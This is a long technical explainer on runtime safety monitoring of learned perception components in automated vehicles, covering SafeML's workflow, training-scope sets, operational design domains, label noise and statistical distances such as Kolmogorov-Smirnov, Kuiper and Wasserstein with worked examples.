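# Safety monitoring of machine-learning components in autonomous vehicles: acquiring data, comparing it with the training scope, and acting on the result

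## What the workflow monitors and how its stages fit together

In an automated vehicle, perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the surroundings, planning software uses this to pick a path and a speed, and control software turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers write some of this software as explicit rules and train other parts on data. The trained parts, such as object detectors and traffic-sign classifiers, are called learned components. Because a learned component is reliable only on data that resemble its training data, engineers can pair it with a monitor, a separate function that judges during the drive whether the vehicle should rely on the component's output.

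Most learned components in vehicles are deep neural networks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that these networks are widely used in perception and other parts of the driving software, and list weak generalisation and weak robustness among their limitations. Engineers accept these limitations because some tasks have few alternatives. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a review of the field, give the example of finding pedestrians in colour camera images. Rule-based software can do some of this work. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, sort clusters of lidar points by shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians, but this method cannot read the number painted on a speed-limit sign.

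### Why a good test score does not carry over to the road

A classifier that receives a camera image of a 60 km/h sign should output "speed limit 60". If it outputs 80, the planning software uses a limit that is 20 km/h too high. This mistake is easy to make because speed-limit signs share a shape, a colour scheme and often a digit.

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) presented the usual test bed for such classifiers, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), in *Man vs. Computer*. It has 51,840 labelled images in 43 classes. They cut the images from about ten hours of daylight video that they filmed while driving in Germany in March, October and November 2010. The benchmark includes 30 images of each of more than 1,700 physical signs, taken as the car approached the sign.

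Neural networks reached high accuracy on this benchmark early. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum lists human performance at 98.84%, a committee of neural networks at 99.46% and the best entry at 99.71%. Stallkamp and colleagues put all 30 images of each physical sign into either the training data or the test data, so no classifier was tested on a sign it had trained on. But both sets come from the same ten hours of driving, recorded in daylight in Germany during three months of 2010. A 99% score on GTSRB therefore measures accuracy only in those conditions, and not at night. The team also labelled 70 classes of sign but discarded 27 rare ones, so a GTSRB classifier has no correct answer to give for those signs.

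Bad weather can make a network much less accurate than it was in validation. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, trained a network to 99.6% accuracy on GTSRB validation images. They then altered half of the test images with software filters that imitate conditions such as fog and frost, and accuracy on the whole test set fell to about 64%. If accuracy on the unaltered half stayed near 99.6%, the network classified fewer than three in ten of the altered images correctly. Real fog might reduce accuracy by more or less than the simulated conditions did.

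A sharp image can also lie outside the data that the component learned from. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) considers a stop-sign detector built for Germany whose vehicle crosses into France, or whose signs get a new design. It also works out what this does to a safety claim. Let *f* be the probability of a safety-related failure inside the scope for which the developers tested the component, and *q* the probability that the vehicle is using it outside that scope. The failure probability outside is unknown, so a cautious engineer sets it to 1, and the bound becomes:

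probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ *f* × (1 − *q*) + *q*

Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 0.3% and *q* is 5%. The bound is then about 5.3%, almost all of it from *q*. Halving the error rate on the test set would barely change the bound, but detecting when the vehicle has left the scope could change it much more.

### The missing labels

The vehicle cannot monitor its classifier by counting errors during the drive, because it does not have the correct labels. A person has checked the label of every training image, but on the road there is only the image and the classifier's own output. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues designed the method in *SafeML* (2020) to address this problem, which also affects machine-learning systems outside cars. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) describe how engineers use changes in the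 data as a proxy for performance, since true labels are often unavailable in operation.

The classifier's own confidence score is not a reliable check on its answers. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network can be wrong with high confidence. The score also comes from the same training and data as the answer, so it is prone to the same noise and biases.

### Conditions, data and errors

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, traffic and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The training scope is the range of data that the component learned from. The two may differ because designers specify the ODD, while the training scope depends on what the recordings happened to contain. For example, if a vehicle's ODD includes German roads at night, driving there after dark would be within the ODD but outside the training scope of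 a GTSRB classifier.

Testing cannot close this gap completely. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate image-based perception over a complete ODD because there are too many possible inputs. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that highway driving alone would require 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving.

Distribution shift occurs when operational data has a different distribution from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several causes. Fog or a failing sensor changes how an image looks but not its content. A known kind of object can also appear with unfamiliar attributes, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data. Ferreira and colleagues treat novelty as a separate threat, in which the object belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on.

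Shift is a property of a whole collection of data. A single input that does not come from the training distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The component may still handle an OOD input correctly. For example, the classifier may correctly read a 60 sign through light fog that never occurred in training, but misread another in perfect daylight. Ferreira and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope when the model's output on it is wrong, whether or not the input looks familiar. They argue for grading monitors on how well those monitors catch such errors.

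This is a problem for any distance-based method, because it measures how unfamiliar the data is and has to infer error from that. Aslansefat and colleagues concede that some classifiers tolerate a certain amount of shift, so the distance can rise without any loss of accuracy. Accuracy can also fall while the distance stays low, as a result of what Naveed and colleagues call concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. If a road authority kept the design of a sign but changed its meaning, the new images would match the training images and the classifier would be wrong.

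### One pass through the workflow

For the 60 km/h sign, the developers draw a sample from the training images before the vehicle leaves the factory and store it as the Training Scope Set (TSS). Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison, so *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) extracted features from the GTSRB images. These features are numbers that the last layer of the network computes from each image. The software can then calculate each feature's empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which gives, for every value *x*, the share of the sample at or below *x*.

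On the road, the vehicle collects images in a buffer until it has enough for a comparison; this group is called the operational batch. In the SafeML documentation, the software sorts the images by predicted label because the true label is missing, so everything the classifier labelled "60" is compared with the stored 60s. This can help reveal errors, because if fog makes the classifier label 80s as 60s, the mislabelled images may increase the distance between that group and the stored 60s. However, it also makes the monitor depend on the outputs it is supposed to check.

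The batch needs to be varied as well as large. In the original GTSRB video, a single sign produced roughly 5 to 250 images, depending on how fast the car passed, and consecutive images were nearly identical. A buffer of fifty "60" images might therefore contain only images of the same sign.

The monitor next computes a statistical distance, which measures how far the batch's ECDFs are from those of the TSS, and compares it with a threshold. SafeML's original workflow has three branches. If the distance is below the threshold, the vehicle keeps using the classifier and stores the distance for reporting. If it is slightly above, the monitor requests more data. If it is far above, the vehicle takes a safety action, which in Aslansefat and colleagues' example is asking the driver to take over. For a speed-limit sign, a milder action might be enough, such as using the limit stored in the map.

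The distance is measured for the batch as a whole, so one misread sign among many ordinary images barely changes it. The method therefore suits conditions that last, such as a bank of fog or driving in a foreign country, but works poorly for a single odd sign.

Evaluation comes later, when someone labels the recorded images and checks whether the alarms were correct. Aslam and colleagues collect data for this in their test vehicle, where every alarm automatically starts a recording. These recordings can reveal false alarms, but developers also need samples from periods without alarms to find the errors the monitor missed.

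| Stage | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the reference | Labelled training data | TSS and its ECDFs | The sample leaves out conditions that the training data covered |
| Collect | Unlabelled images and predicted labels | Operational batch | Too few images, or many images of one sign |
| Compare | TSS and batch | Statistical distance | Errors occur on familiar-looking data, and the distance stays small |
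| Decide | Distance and threshold | Continue, collect more data, or alarm | A low threshold floods the system with false alarms; a high one lets dangerous conditions pass |
| Act | Alarm and state of the vehicle | Safety action | The action comes too late or is itself dangerous |
| Evaluate | Recorded data with labels added later | Counts of correct, false and missed alarms | Nobody recorded the missed cases |

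### Where SafeML came from and how its versions divide the work

Researchers at the University of Hull, the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern and Nuremberg Tech started SafeML together. Their 2020 paper uses a self-driving car only as an illustration. Its experiments used three artificial datasets, each with two features and two classes, and a public collection of simulated network traffic containing cyberattacks.

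Aslansefat and colleagues used distances to estimate the accuracy of five classifiers on one artificial dataset, the XOR data, and compared each estimate with the lowest accuracy observed over ten test runs. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two ECDFs, four of the five estimates came within seven percentage points. The fifth classifier was linear, and no straight line can separate the XOR classes. Its accuracy fell to 51% in its worst run, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 77%, and another distance gave 99%. The team had reasoned that overestimating a classifier's error does no harm to safety, but here the method underestimated the error of the classifier for which a warning was most needed.

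The 2020 version has two phases. In the offline training phase, the developers train the classifier on trusted data, measure its performance and store the statistics of each class. The online application phase covers the buffer, the comparison and the response. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) keeps the two phases but calls them the design phase and the runtime phase. It also states that everything else depends on the training dataset being comprehensive and representative.

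The workflow in the 2022 paper by Farhad and colleagues has three stages, acquisition, training and operation. Acquisition takes place during development and does not involve collecting images on the road. It uses a training dataset and a testing dataset to determine how many operational samples the monitor will need. In the training stage, the developers build the model, draw the TSS and run the model on held-out data. They then measure how far the misclassified examples lie from the TSS and use the result as the initial threshold. In operation, the monitor fills the batch, computes the distance and, if it exceeds the threshold, sends a signal that starts an action chosen by the user. This version addresses a practical complaint about its predecessor, which left both the batch size and the threshold to the user.

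Farhad and colleagues tested the procedure on GTSRB and in CARLA, an open-source simulator for training and testing automated driving software in virtual towns. In CARLA, they ran a simulated car under safe, moderate and dangerous driver profiles, which differed in speed, obedience to traffic signs and distance from other cars, and trained classifiers on the resulting data. These classifiers dealt with driving styles and did not interpret camera images, so the CARLA results support the statistical procedure more than they support its use in perception. However, a simulator does provide the correct label for every moment of the drive.

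Neither version of the workflow has a stage to check whether alarms raised in service were correct. The researchers checked alarms in their experiments, where they had labels, but the workflow they give users ends with the action.

### What a distance check leaves out

Ferreira and colleagues organized their review around five concerns that a safety engineer would have about any monitor: threats, requirements, detection, reaction and evaluation. They observe that most research on monitoring learned components deals with detection. SafeML's statistical methods also deal almost entirely with detection.

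The review's list of threats includes ordinary errors on familiar data and deliberate attacks, as well as the various forms of shift and novelty. A distance check can do little to detect ordinary errors, because the inputs are not unusual. It may also miss an attack that alters a single sign, because the other images in the batch dilute the effect.

Requirements connect the monitor to the accidents it should prevent. For a mobile robot that must not hit people, engineers can write a simple rule that compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No such rule exists for the pixels of a camera image, and a threshold on statistical distance doesn't provide one because it ignores how dangerous an error would be. For example, misreading a speed limit of 60 as 50 makes the car drive slowly, but misreading it as 80 makes it drive too fast, which is more dangerous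 on some roads than on others. Aslam and colleagues go further by using a hazard analysis of the vehicle to set limits on how much perception models may disagree. They run several different models side by side and exclude any whose output deviates from the others beyond these limits.

Most studies in the review raise a warning but don't specify how the vehicle should react. The two usual reactions are handing control to a human, which is hazardous when there are only seconds to respond, and emergency braking, which may be unsafe on a highway. The vehicle of Aslam and colleagues has an intermediate option. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data and switches perception to the rule-based lidar software when it finds one.

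Finally, Ferreira and colleagues want evaluation to cover more than the number of correct alarms. The monitor should also keep the whole system out of dangerous states, leave it available for use, and run within its time and hardware limits. Safety and availability conflict, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every batch would miss no errors, but the vehicle would hardly ever drive itself.

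## Recording the training scope before deployment

A monitor that compares road data with training data needs a record of the training data on board. In SafeML, as Farhad and colleagues summarise it, this record contains an ECDF for each feature of each class. *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) reports 39,209 training images in the 43 classes of GTSRB, so 100 features per image would give 4,300 ECDFs, each with about 900 values on average. Means and variances take much less space, but distributions with different shapes can have the same mean and variance.

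The TSS reduces the computation on the road. In the 2022 workflow, the developers draw it uniformly at random from the network's training images, so it contains few images of rare signs. A sign that makes up 0.5% of the training images will have about five images in a TSS of 1,000. An ECDF of five values rises in steps of 0.2, so sizeable distances will appear by chance even when nothing on the road has changed. Drawing a fixed number of images from each class would avoid this.

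The five images may also show only one or two physical signs, since GTSRB has 30 images of each. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, had the same problem with pictures of airport runways. Pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split would leak information from the training set into the validation set, so they split their data by runway instead of by image. For traffic signs, developers would split by physical sign. Otherwise the held-out images that they use to set the threshold would be too close to the TSS, and the threshold would be too low.

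### What the reference data must satisfy

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) say in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a dataset should cover the intended ODD, contain nothing from outside it, be free of distortions from collection and processing, and have a suitable balance within and between classes. The SafeML workflow adds the condition that the labels carry no uncertainty, and Farhad and colleagues leave wrong labels to future work.

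A short calculation shows what wrong labels do. Suppose that a share *ε* of the images stored as "60" really show 80 signs, and that on the road a share *δ* of the images that the classifier labels "60" also show 80s. If these are typical 80s, the two ECDFs for one feature are approximately:

reference = (1 − *ε*) × *F*₆₀ + *ε* × *F*₈₀

batch = (1 − *δ*) × *F*₆₀ + *δ* × *F*₈₀

The largest gap between the reference and batch distributions is |*δ* − *ε*| × *D*, where *D* is the largest gap between *F*₆₀ and *F*₈₀. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong, a batch in which 5% of the "60" images are misread 80s has a distance of zero, while a batch without errors has a distance of 0.05 × *D*.

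Experiments with other detectors support the same conclusion. Hodge and colleagues describe a study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues that tested 20 OOD detection methods with unreliable training labels. Detection became clearly worse, in ways that were hard to predict, and many methods could not distinguish familiar images that the classifier got wrong from unfamiliar images.

Checking every label takes a lot of work. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, guidelines from a French working group with members from the rail, aerospace and car industries, recommend that experts check a representative subset. They also recommend giving annotators images in random order, because similar images are often stored together and labelling many of them in a row can lead to repeated mistakes. Their formula for the size of a test set can also be used to plan the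 label check. If *n* randomly chosen labels contain no error, the true error rate is below (2/*n*) × ln(1/*a*) with confidence 1 − *a*. At 95% confidence this is about 6/*n*, so 600 correct labels put the error rate below 1%. The formula assumes independent samples, so it would not apply to 600 images of the same 20 physical signs.

Balance is harder because training and monitoring need different proportions of images. Cappi and colleagues accept that developers may over-represent difficult situations in the training set, since the network learns more from them, and require realistic proportions only for measuring performance. But a TSS drawn uniformly from the training set will have roughly the same proportions as that set. Suppose 30% of the stored "60" images come from night drives. On a sunny day the batch contains only daylight images, and the distance for a feature that responds to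 brightness can reach 0.3 even though every image is familiar. On a night drive it can reach 0.7.

Realistic proportions would not remove this effect, because a batch that the vehicle collects within a few minutes nearly always comes from one kind of weather and light. Developers could store one TSS for day and another for night, provided the vehicle can reliably choose between them.

An alarm after dark is correct if the training data contain no night images, but false if they contain some and the random draw left them out of the TSS. An image's presence in the TSS also does not prove that the network learned from it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that the network may fail to learn because it appears in only a few training images. The monitor would still treat the sign as familiar because it is in the TSS.

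### Listed conditions and recorded data

The ODD describes the scope as a list of conditions, which standards arrange in a tree from general to specific. People can read and check such a list, and it exists before anyone records an image. But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures.

One reason a scene can be inside the operational design domain (ODD) but outside the training scope is that it combines conditions the training data contains only separately. Suppose an ODD permits moderate rain and night driving, and the training recordings include rainy afternoons and dry nights but no rainy nights. When the vehicle approaches a 60 km/h sign on a rainy night, headlights glare off the wet sign and drops on the lens smear the digits. The network then has to read the sign without ever having trained on rain and darkness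 together.

Dario and colleagues found mismatches in both directions when they built a runway detector for landing aircraft. They defined the ODD mainly by limits on the aircraft's distance, angles of approach and attitude. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, met these limits, and the team removed the rest. They then altered the 2,212 test images with blur, noise, fog and changes of brightness, without changing the recorded position and attitude. Their ODD monitor checked only position and attitude, so it could not detect any of these alterations. The written ODD did require clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather information with which to check this. A listed attribute is therefore useful to a monitor only if the vehicle can measure it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats being in the ODD and being in the training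 distribution as separate requirements, and calls for a system architecture that ensures the component receives only inputs that meet both.

The alternative is to derive the boundary from the recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state, for example a combination of speed and altitude, as an anchor point. Around each anchor they place a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state *x*, they combine the *N* functions:

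*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(*x*))

The state counts as inside the training scope if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold, which is set on held-out recordings so that only a chosen share of valid states falls outside. If *x* consisted of rain intensity and light level, the rainy night would have no anchor nearby, so *α*(*x*) would be close to 0 even though each value lies within its recorded range.

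Simple geometric boundaries are much worse than the anchor method at excluding such holes. In one test, the team removed a region from a set of aircraft data and checked whether each method accepted points from inside it. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the recordings, wrongly accepted 54.7% of them. The anchor method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the team supplied examples from the region marked as outside the boundary.

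This strictness makes the method reject many valid states. Christensen and colleagues applied it to two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft whose true ODD was known. More than 99% of the states it accepted were inside the ODD, but it recognised only 59% of the valid states for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. For a monitor of a learned component, some of these rejections are appropriate, since the component has no data from those parts either. A more serious weakness is that the boundary includes any unsafe conditions present in the recordings. The team has also not tested the method with mislabelled samples or with a shift between development and operation. Its inputs are a few measured quantities, so it would not detect dirt on a camera lens unless a sensor reported it.

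Developers could connect the list to the data by labelling the training images with ODD attributes and counting, for example, how many show rain at night. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can recognise such attributes without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, weather and worn or illegible signage. Given a plain list of the concepts, GPT-4o found the right one in 40% of the images. Its recall rose to 73% when the team divided the task among five expert roles and prescribed reasoning steps for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%.

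Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a sensor on board, where a missed condition could let the system run when it should not, but good enough for offline work under human supervision. Even in offline work, a model that recognised rain and darkness 73% of the time each, with independent errors, would find only about half of the images that show a rainy night. The main test did not measure false detections, because each image had a single correct label, and most of the images were taken by day. The team tested only models from 2024 and 2025, so those of late 2026 may well score higher.

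### Which features to compare

SafeML uses the images themselves to describe the scope, so someone still has to choose what to measure in them. Raw pixels are a poor choice because a single pixel has little fixed meaning. If a sign sits slightly further to the left in the frame, a red pixel can turn white although nothing relevant has changed. In their 2023 experiments on GTSRB, Farhad and colleagues found only a small difference between the pixel distances of normal and shifted images. The distances differed much more when they first passed the images through the classifier and used the 100 outputs of its last layer. GTSRB has only 43 classes, so this is presumably the last layer before the class scores.

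They then used principal component analysis to replace the 100 features with 11 weighted combinations of them, which kept at least 85% of the variance. This method finds the combination along which the data vary most, then the one with the most remaining variation, and so on. For 43 classes, this reduces the number of ECDFs from 4,300 to 473. The vehicle must also store the weights so that it can compute the same 11 combinations for each new image.

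The discarded variance, though at most 15%, may be important for monitoring. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the reference images vary along them, and new conditions may appear in directions where those images vary little. Suppose one feature responds to streaks of rain and the reference data contain almost no rain. The feature hardly varies, so the analysis gives it almost no weight. It could then change a great deal on a rainy road with little effect on the distance.

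The distance measures also handle one feature at a time, and Farhad and colleagues average the results. As with the rainy night, a combination of features can be new even when each feature has a familiar distribution. Averaging also weakens the effect of a change in a single feature. If the distance for one of 11 features rises by 0.5, the average rises by less than 0.05. Distances that treat all features jointly would help detect new combinations, but the team notes that they tend to need a lot of computation.

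### The price of using the classifier's own features

SafeML's designers presented it as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any classifier because it does not use the classifier's internals. The version with last-layer features loses this property, and *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) calls it "model-specific". Farhad and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that they use the network only to extract features, and that the alternative would be to train a second network to do this.

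The point about cost is fair, but the monitor can still share the classifier's errors. The calculation with wrong labels assumed that misread 80s look like typical 80s, but in the classifier's last layer they often will not. The classifier answers "60" because the layer's outputs for that image resemble those for a 60. The distance may still rise if these outputs lie at the edge of the stored 60s, but when the classifier is confident in its mistake, they lie well inside that group and the monitor cannot detect the error. The 2022 experiment on GTSRB provides little evidence about this case. Farhad and colleagues left one class out of the training data to obtain enough errors, and most of the misclassified images came from that class. The distances separated correct from incorrect answers well, but mainly for a sign the network had never learned, not for confusions between signs in its training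 data.

Dario and colleagues class such a monitor with the methods that look for model errors, not with OOD monitors, because an unusual value in an inner layer can come from unusual data or from the network's poor handling of ordinary data, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Their own OOD monitor computes four properties directly from the image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It flags an image if any property is extreme compared with the training images. This check shares no errors with the network and should react to glare or thick fog, but it would miss a foreign speed-limit sign in good light because all four values would be ordinary.

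There are also reasons to take the features from the monitored network itself. In their master's thesis with Volvo Cars, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Wang (2025) considered two general-purpose feature extractors but chose the inner layers of the object detector they wanted to monitor. The monitor then reacts to the same aspects of the image as the detector, and the vehicle computes the features only once.

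The choice of reference data affects which images a monitor treats as outside the training scope. In the thesis's comparison, images from one simulated city lay about 180 to 200 from the centre of the reference data, images from other simulated towns 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs 260 to 280. The thesis describes training the detector on seven towns but treats only the one city as the training distribution in this comparison. The detector may therefore have been trained on the other towns too, in which case their large distances would be false alarms.

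### Matching the recording chain

The measured distance between operational data and training data also rises when the camera changes. Cappi and colleagues recommend collecting the dataset with equipment and processing as close as possible to those used in operation, including the same resolution and recording frequency. They advise lossless compression where possible, and ask developers to identify any remaining differences and estimate their effects. Developers can degrade sharp recordings to match a cheaper production camera, but they cannot recover detail that was never recorded.

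Software settings matter as much as the lens. Chen and Wang used a YOLOv5 detector, which normally adapts its input size to the shape of the image. They fixed the input size at 640 × 640 pixels because the number of features would otherwise vary from image to image, and the monitor could not compare them.

If a production car has a different camera from the development car, every batch of its data will be farther from the training data, even in perfect weather. The monitor might then raise alarms constantly. Engineers could raise the threshold to stop them, but the monitor might then miss real fog. It is better to test the production car before release by driving it in conditions that the training data cover well. The distances on that drive should be about as small as those between two samples of the training data.

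The record must also continue to match the deployed system. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings among the causes of shift, and a workshop may replace a camera with a newer model. Retraining the network changes its last-layer features, so developers must then recompute the TSS and its ECDFs from the original images. Cappi and colleagues therefore require that developers be able to restore or regenerate any data used for training or testing, and suggest cryptographic checksums to reveal unintended changes.

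## Measuring how far operational data lies from the training data

During a drive, the monitor compares two samples of each feature: the stored training values and the values from the latest operational batch. It measures the difference as a distance, a number that grows as the samples become less alike. SafeML offers several distances because samples can differ in several ways. For example, a batch can have higher values overall, or the same average with a wider spread.

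### Five distances between ECDFs

In the formulas below, *F*(*x*) is the ECDF of the training values of one feature and *G*(*x*) is the ECDF of the batch. The example compares the training sample {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} with two batches. The shifted batch {6, 8, 10, 12, 14} adds 4 to every value. The wider batch {−2, 2, 6, 10, 14} keeps the average of 6 but doubles every value's distance from it.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

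KS = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

At *x* = 4, two of the five training values are at or below *x*, so *F* is 0.4. None of the shifted values are, so *G* is 0. This gap of 0.4 is the largest at any *x*, so the distance is 0.4. For the wider batch, the largest gap is only 0.2.

The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in each direction:

Kuiper = max (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)) + max (*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*))

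For the shifted batch, *G* never rises above *F*, so the second term is zero and the distance is again 0.4. The wider batch has more very low and very high values than the training sample, so *G* runs 0.2 above *F* at the low end and 0.2 below it at the high end. The Kuiper distance adds these gaps to give 0.4, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance counts only one of them. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues recommend Kuiper for samples with the same mean but different variances in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, which extended SafeML to images as SafeML II. Low sun behind a row of trees could cause such a change by making some images brighter and others darker.

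The Cramér-von Mises distance uses the gaps everywhere, not just the largest. It averages the squared gap over all *N* values *z* in the two samples together:

CvM = (1/*N*) × Σ (*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*))²

The Anderson-Darling distance divides each squared gap by a weight before averaging. With *H* as the ECDF of the two samples together, it is:

AD = (1/*N*) × Σ (*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*))² / (*H*(*z*) × (1 − *H*(*z*)))

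The sum leaves out the largest value because the divisor is zero there. Gaps among the extreme values get more weight because the divisor is small near both ends of the range. Statistical software often multiplies both distances by a factor that depends on the sample sizes, so values from different programs may not be comparable.

The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

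*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the Wasserstein distance as the minimum work needed to transform one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, one can compute it by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the absolute differences. Every value in the shifted batch is 4 higher than the value it is paired with, so the distance is 4. For the wider batch, the differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the distance is 2.4.

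| Distance | Shifted batch | Wider batch | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | Largest gap |
| Kuiper | 0.4 | 0.4 | Largest gap upwards plus largest gap downwards |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.12 | 0.024 | Average squared gap |
| Anderson-Darling | 0.66 | 0.19 | Average squared gap, with more weight on extreme values |
| Wasserstein | 4 | 2.4 | Area between the curves |

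The shifted batch is five times as far from the training sample as the wider batch under the Cramér-von Mises distance, but about 3.4 times as far under Anderson-Darling. The ratio is smaller because Anderson-Darling gives more weight to the extremes, which is mainly where the wider batch differs from the training sample. Under the Kuiper distance, the two batches are equally far away. The choice of distance therefore determines which kind of change the monitor reacts to most.

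The distances also differ in their units. If all of a feature's values are multiplied by ten in both samples, the Wasserstein distance grows tenfold and the other four stay the same. When a monitor averages Wasserstein distances over many features, those with large numerical ranges dominate the average unless the developers rescale the features first. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever the samples don't overlap. A batch of {12, 14, 16, 18, 20} and one of {102, 104, 106, 108, 110} are both at distance 1 from the training sample, although their Wasserstein distances are 10 and 100.

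### The Epps-Singleton test

In 2023, Farhad and colleagues added a method that does not use ECDFs. The Epps-Singleton test compares the characteristic functions of the two samples. The characteristic function of a random quantity *X* is the average of e^(*itX*), where *i* is the square root of −1. It contains the same information as the distribution, expressed as waves:

*φ*(*t*) = average of cos(*tX*) + *i* × average of sin(*tX*)

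The test evaluates this function at only two points, *t* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.8, after scaling the data by their spread. Farhad and colleagues took these points from earlier simulations with nine families of distributions. Two cosines and two sines give four averages for each sample. If *d* is the list of the four differences between the samples and *S* is the estimated covariance matrix of those differences, the test statistic is:

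*W*₂ = *d*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *d*

When both samples come from the same distribution and are large enough, *W*₂ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. The monitor can therefore look up how unlikely a value is, without the repeated resampling that SafeML uses for the ECDF distances. Characteristic functions did not reduce the number of images the monitor needs, although Farhad and colleagues had hoped they would.

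### From a batch of images to one number

A traffic-sign monitor has many features and classes, so it has to combine many distances. For each predicted label, it averages the distances over the features and checks whether the difference between the operational and training data could be due to chance.

Grouping images by predicted label can make a group look too normal, because misread images end up in other groups. Suppose a batch contains twenty images of "60" speed-limit signs, and fog makes the classifier label twelve of them "80". The "60" group keeps only the eight images that the classifier read correctly. These are probably the clearest, so the group may make conditions look more normal than they are. Averaging over all groups, or having the vehicle react only to the "60" group, can hide the evidence from the twelve foggy images in the "80" group.

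Distances computed for one feature at a time can miss a new combination of features. Suppose two features always have equal values in the training data, giving the pairs (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6), (8, 8) and (10, 10). On the road, the pairs are (2, 10), (4, 8), (6, 6), (8, 4) and (10, 2). Four of these five combinations never occurred in training, but each feature on its own takes the same values as before, so all five distances are zero for both features.

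Tests that compare all features together can catch such changes. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, checks whether items from the same sample resemble each other more than items from different samples. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran a benchmark of artificial shifts with 1,000 images per test. When the shift removed classes from a set of handwritten digits, this joint test detected it in 60% of cases, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on separate features detected it in at most 27%. On small colour photographs, the figures were 27% and 13%. When the benchmark altered the images and the class proportions together, all the tests did equally well, detecting 100% of the shifts in the digits and about 60% in the photographs.

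### Checking that a distance is not due to chance

Two samples from the same source almost never match exactly. With five values in each, chance produces a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.4 or more in 87% of comparisons, so the shifted batch above would not justify an alarm. With 100 values in each, chance would produce a distance that large less than once in a million comparisons.

The original SafeML did not make this check. SafeML II added a p-value, which is the probability of getting a distance at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It estimates this probability with the bootstrap, a method based on repeated random resampling. The software draws an artificial batch of the same size from the training data, measures its distance from the training data, and repeats this *B* times. The p-value is the share of artificial batches that lie at least as far away as the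 real one:

*p* = (1/*B*) × number of rounds in which *d*(artificial batch, training) ≥ *d*(real batch, training)

SafeML II uses 1,000 rounds and keeps only the distances with a p-value below 0.05. It treats every pixel in each of the three colour channels as a feature, so a 30 by 30 pixel image has 2,700 features. One check of one class therefore takes 2.7 million distance calculations.

Even if nothing has changed, about 5% of the 2,700 feature distances, or 135, will pass the filter by chance. These will be unusually large, since the filter discards the rest, so their average would overstate the difference between a normal batch and the training data.

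The bootstrap also treats the images as independent, but consecutive images of one sign are not. Artificial batches drawn at random from the training data contain many different signs, so their distances will usually be smaller than the real batch's. The p-value for the real batch can therefore be very low just because the car has passed only one sign.

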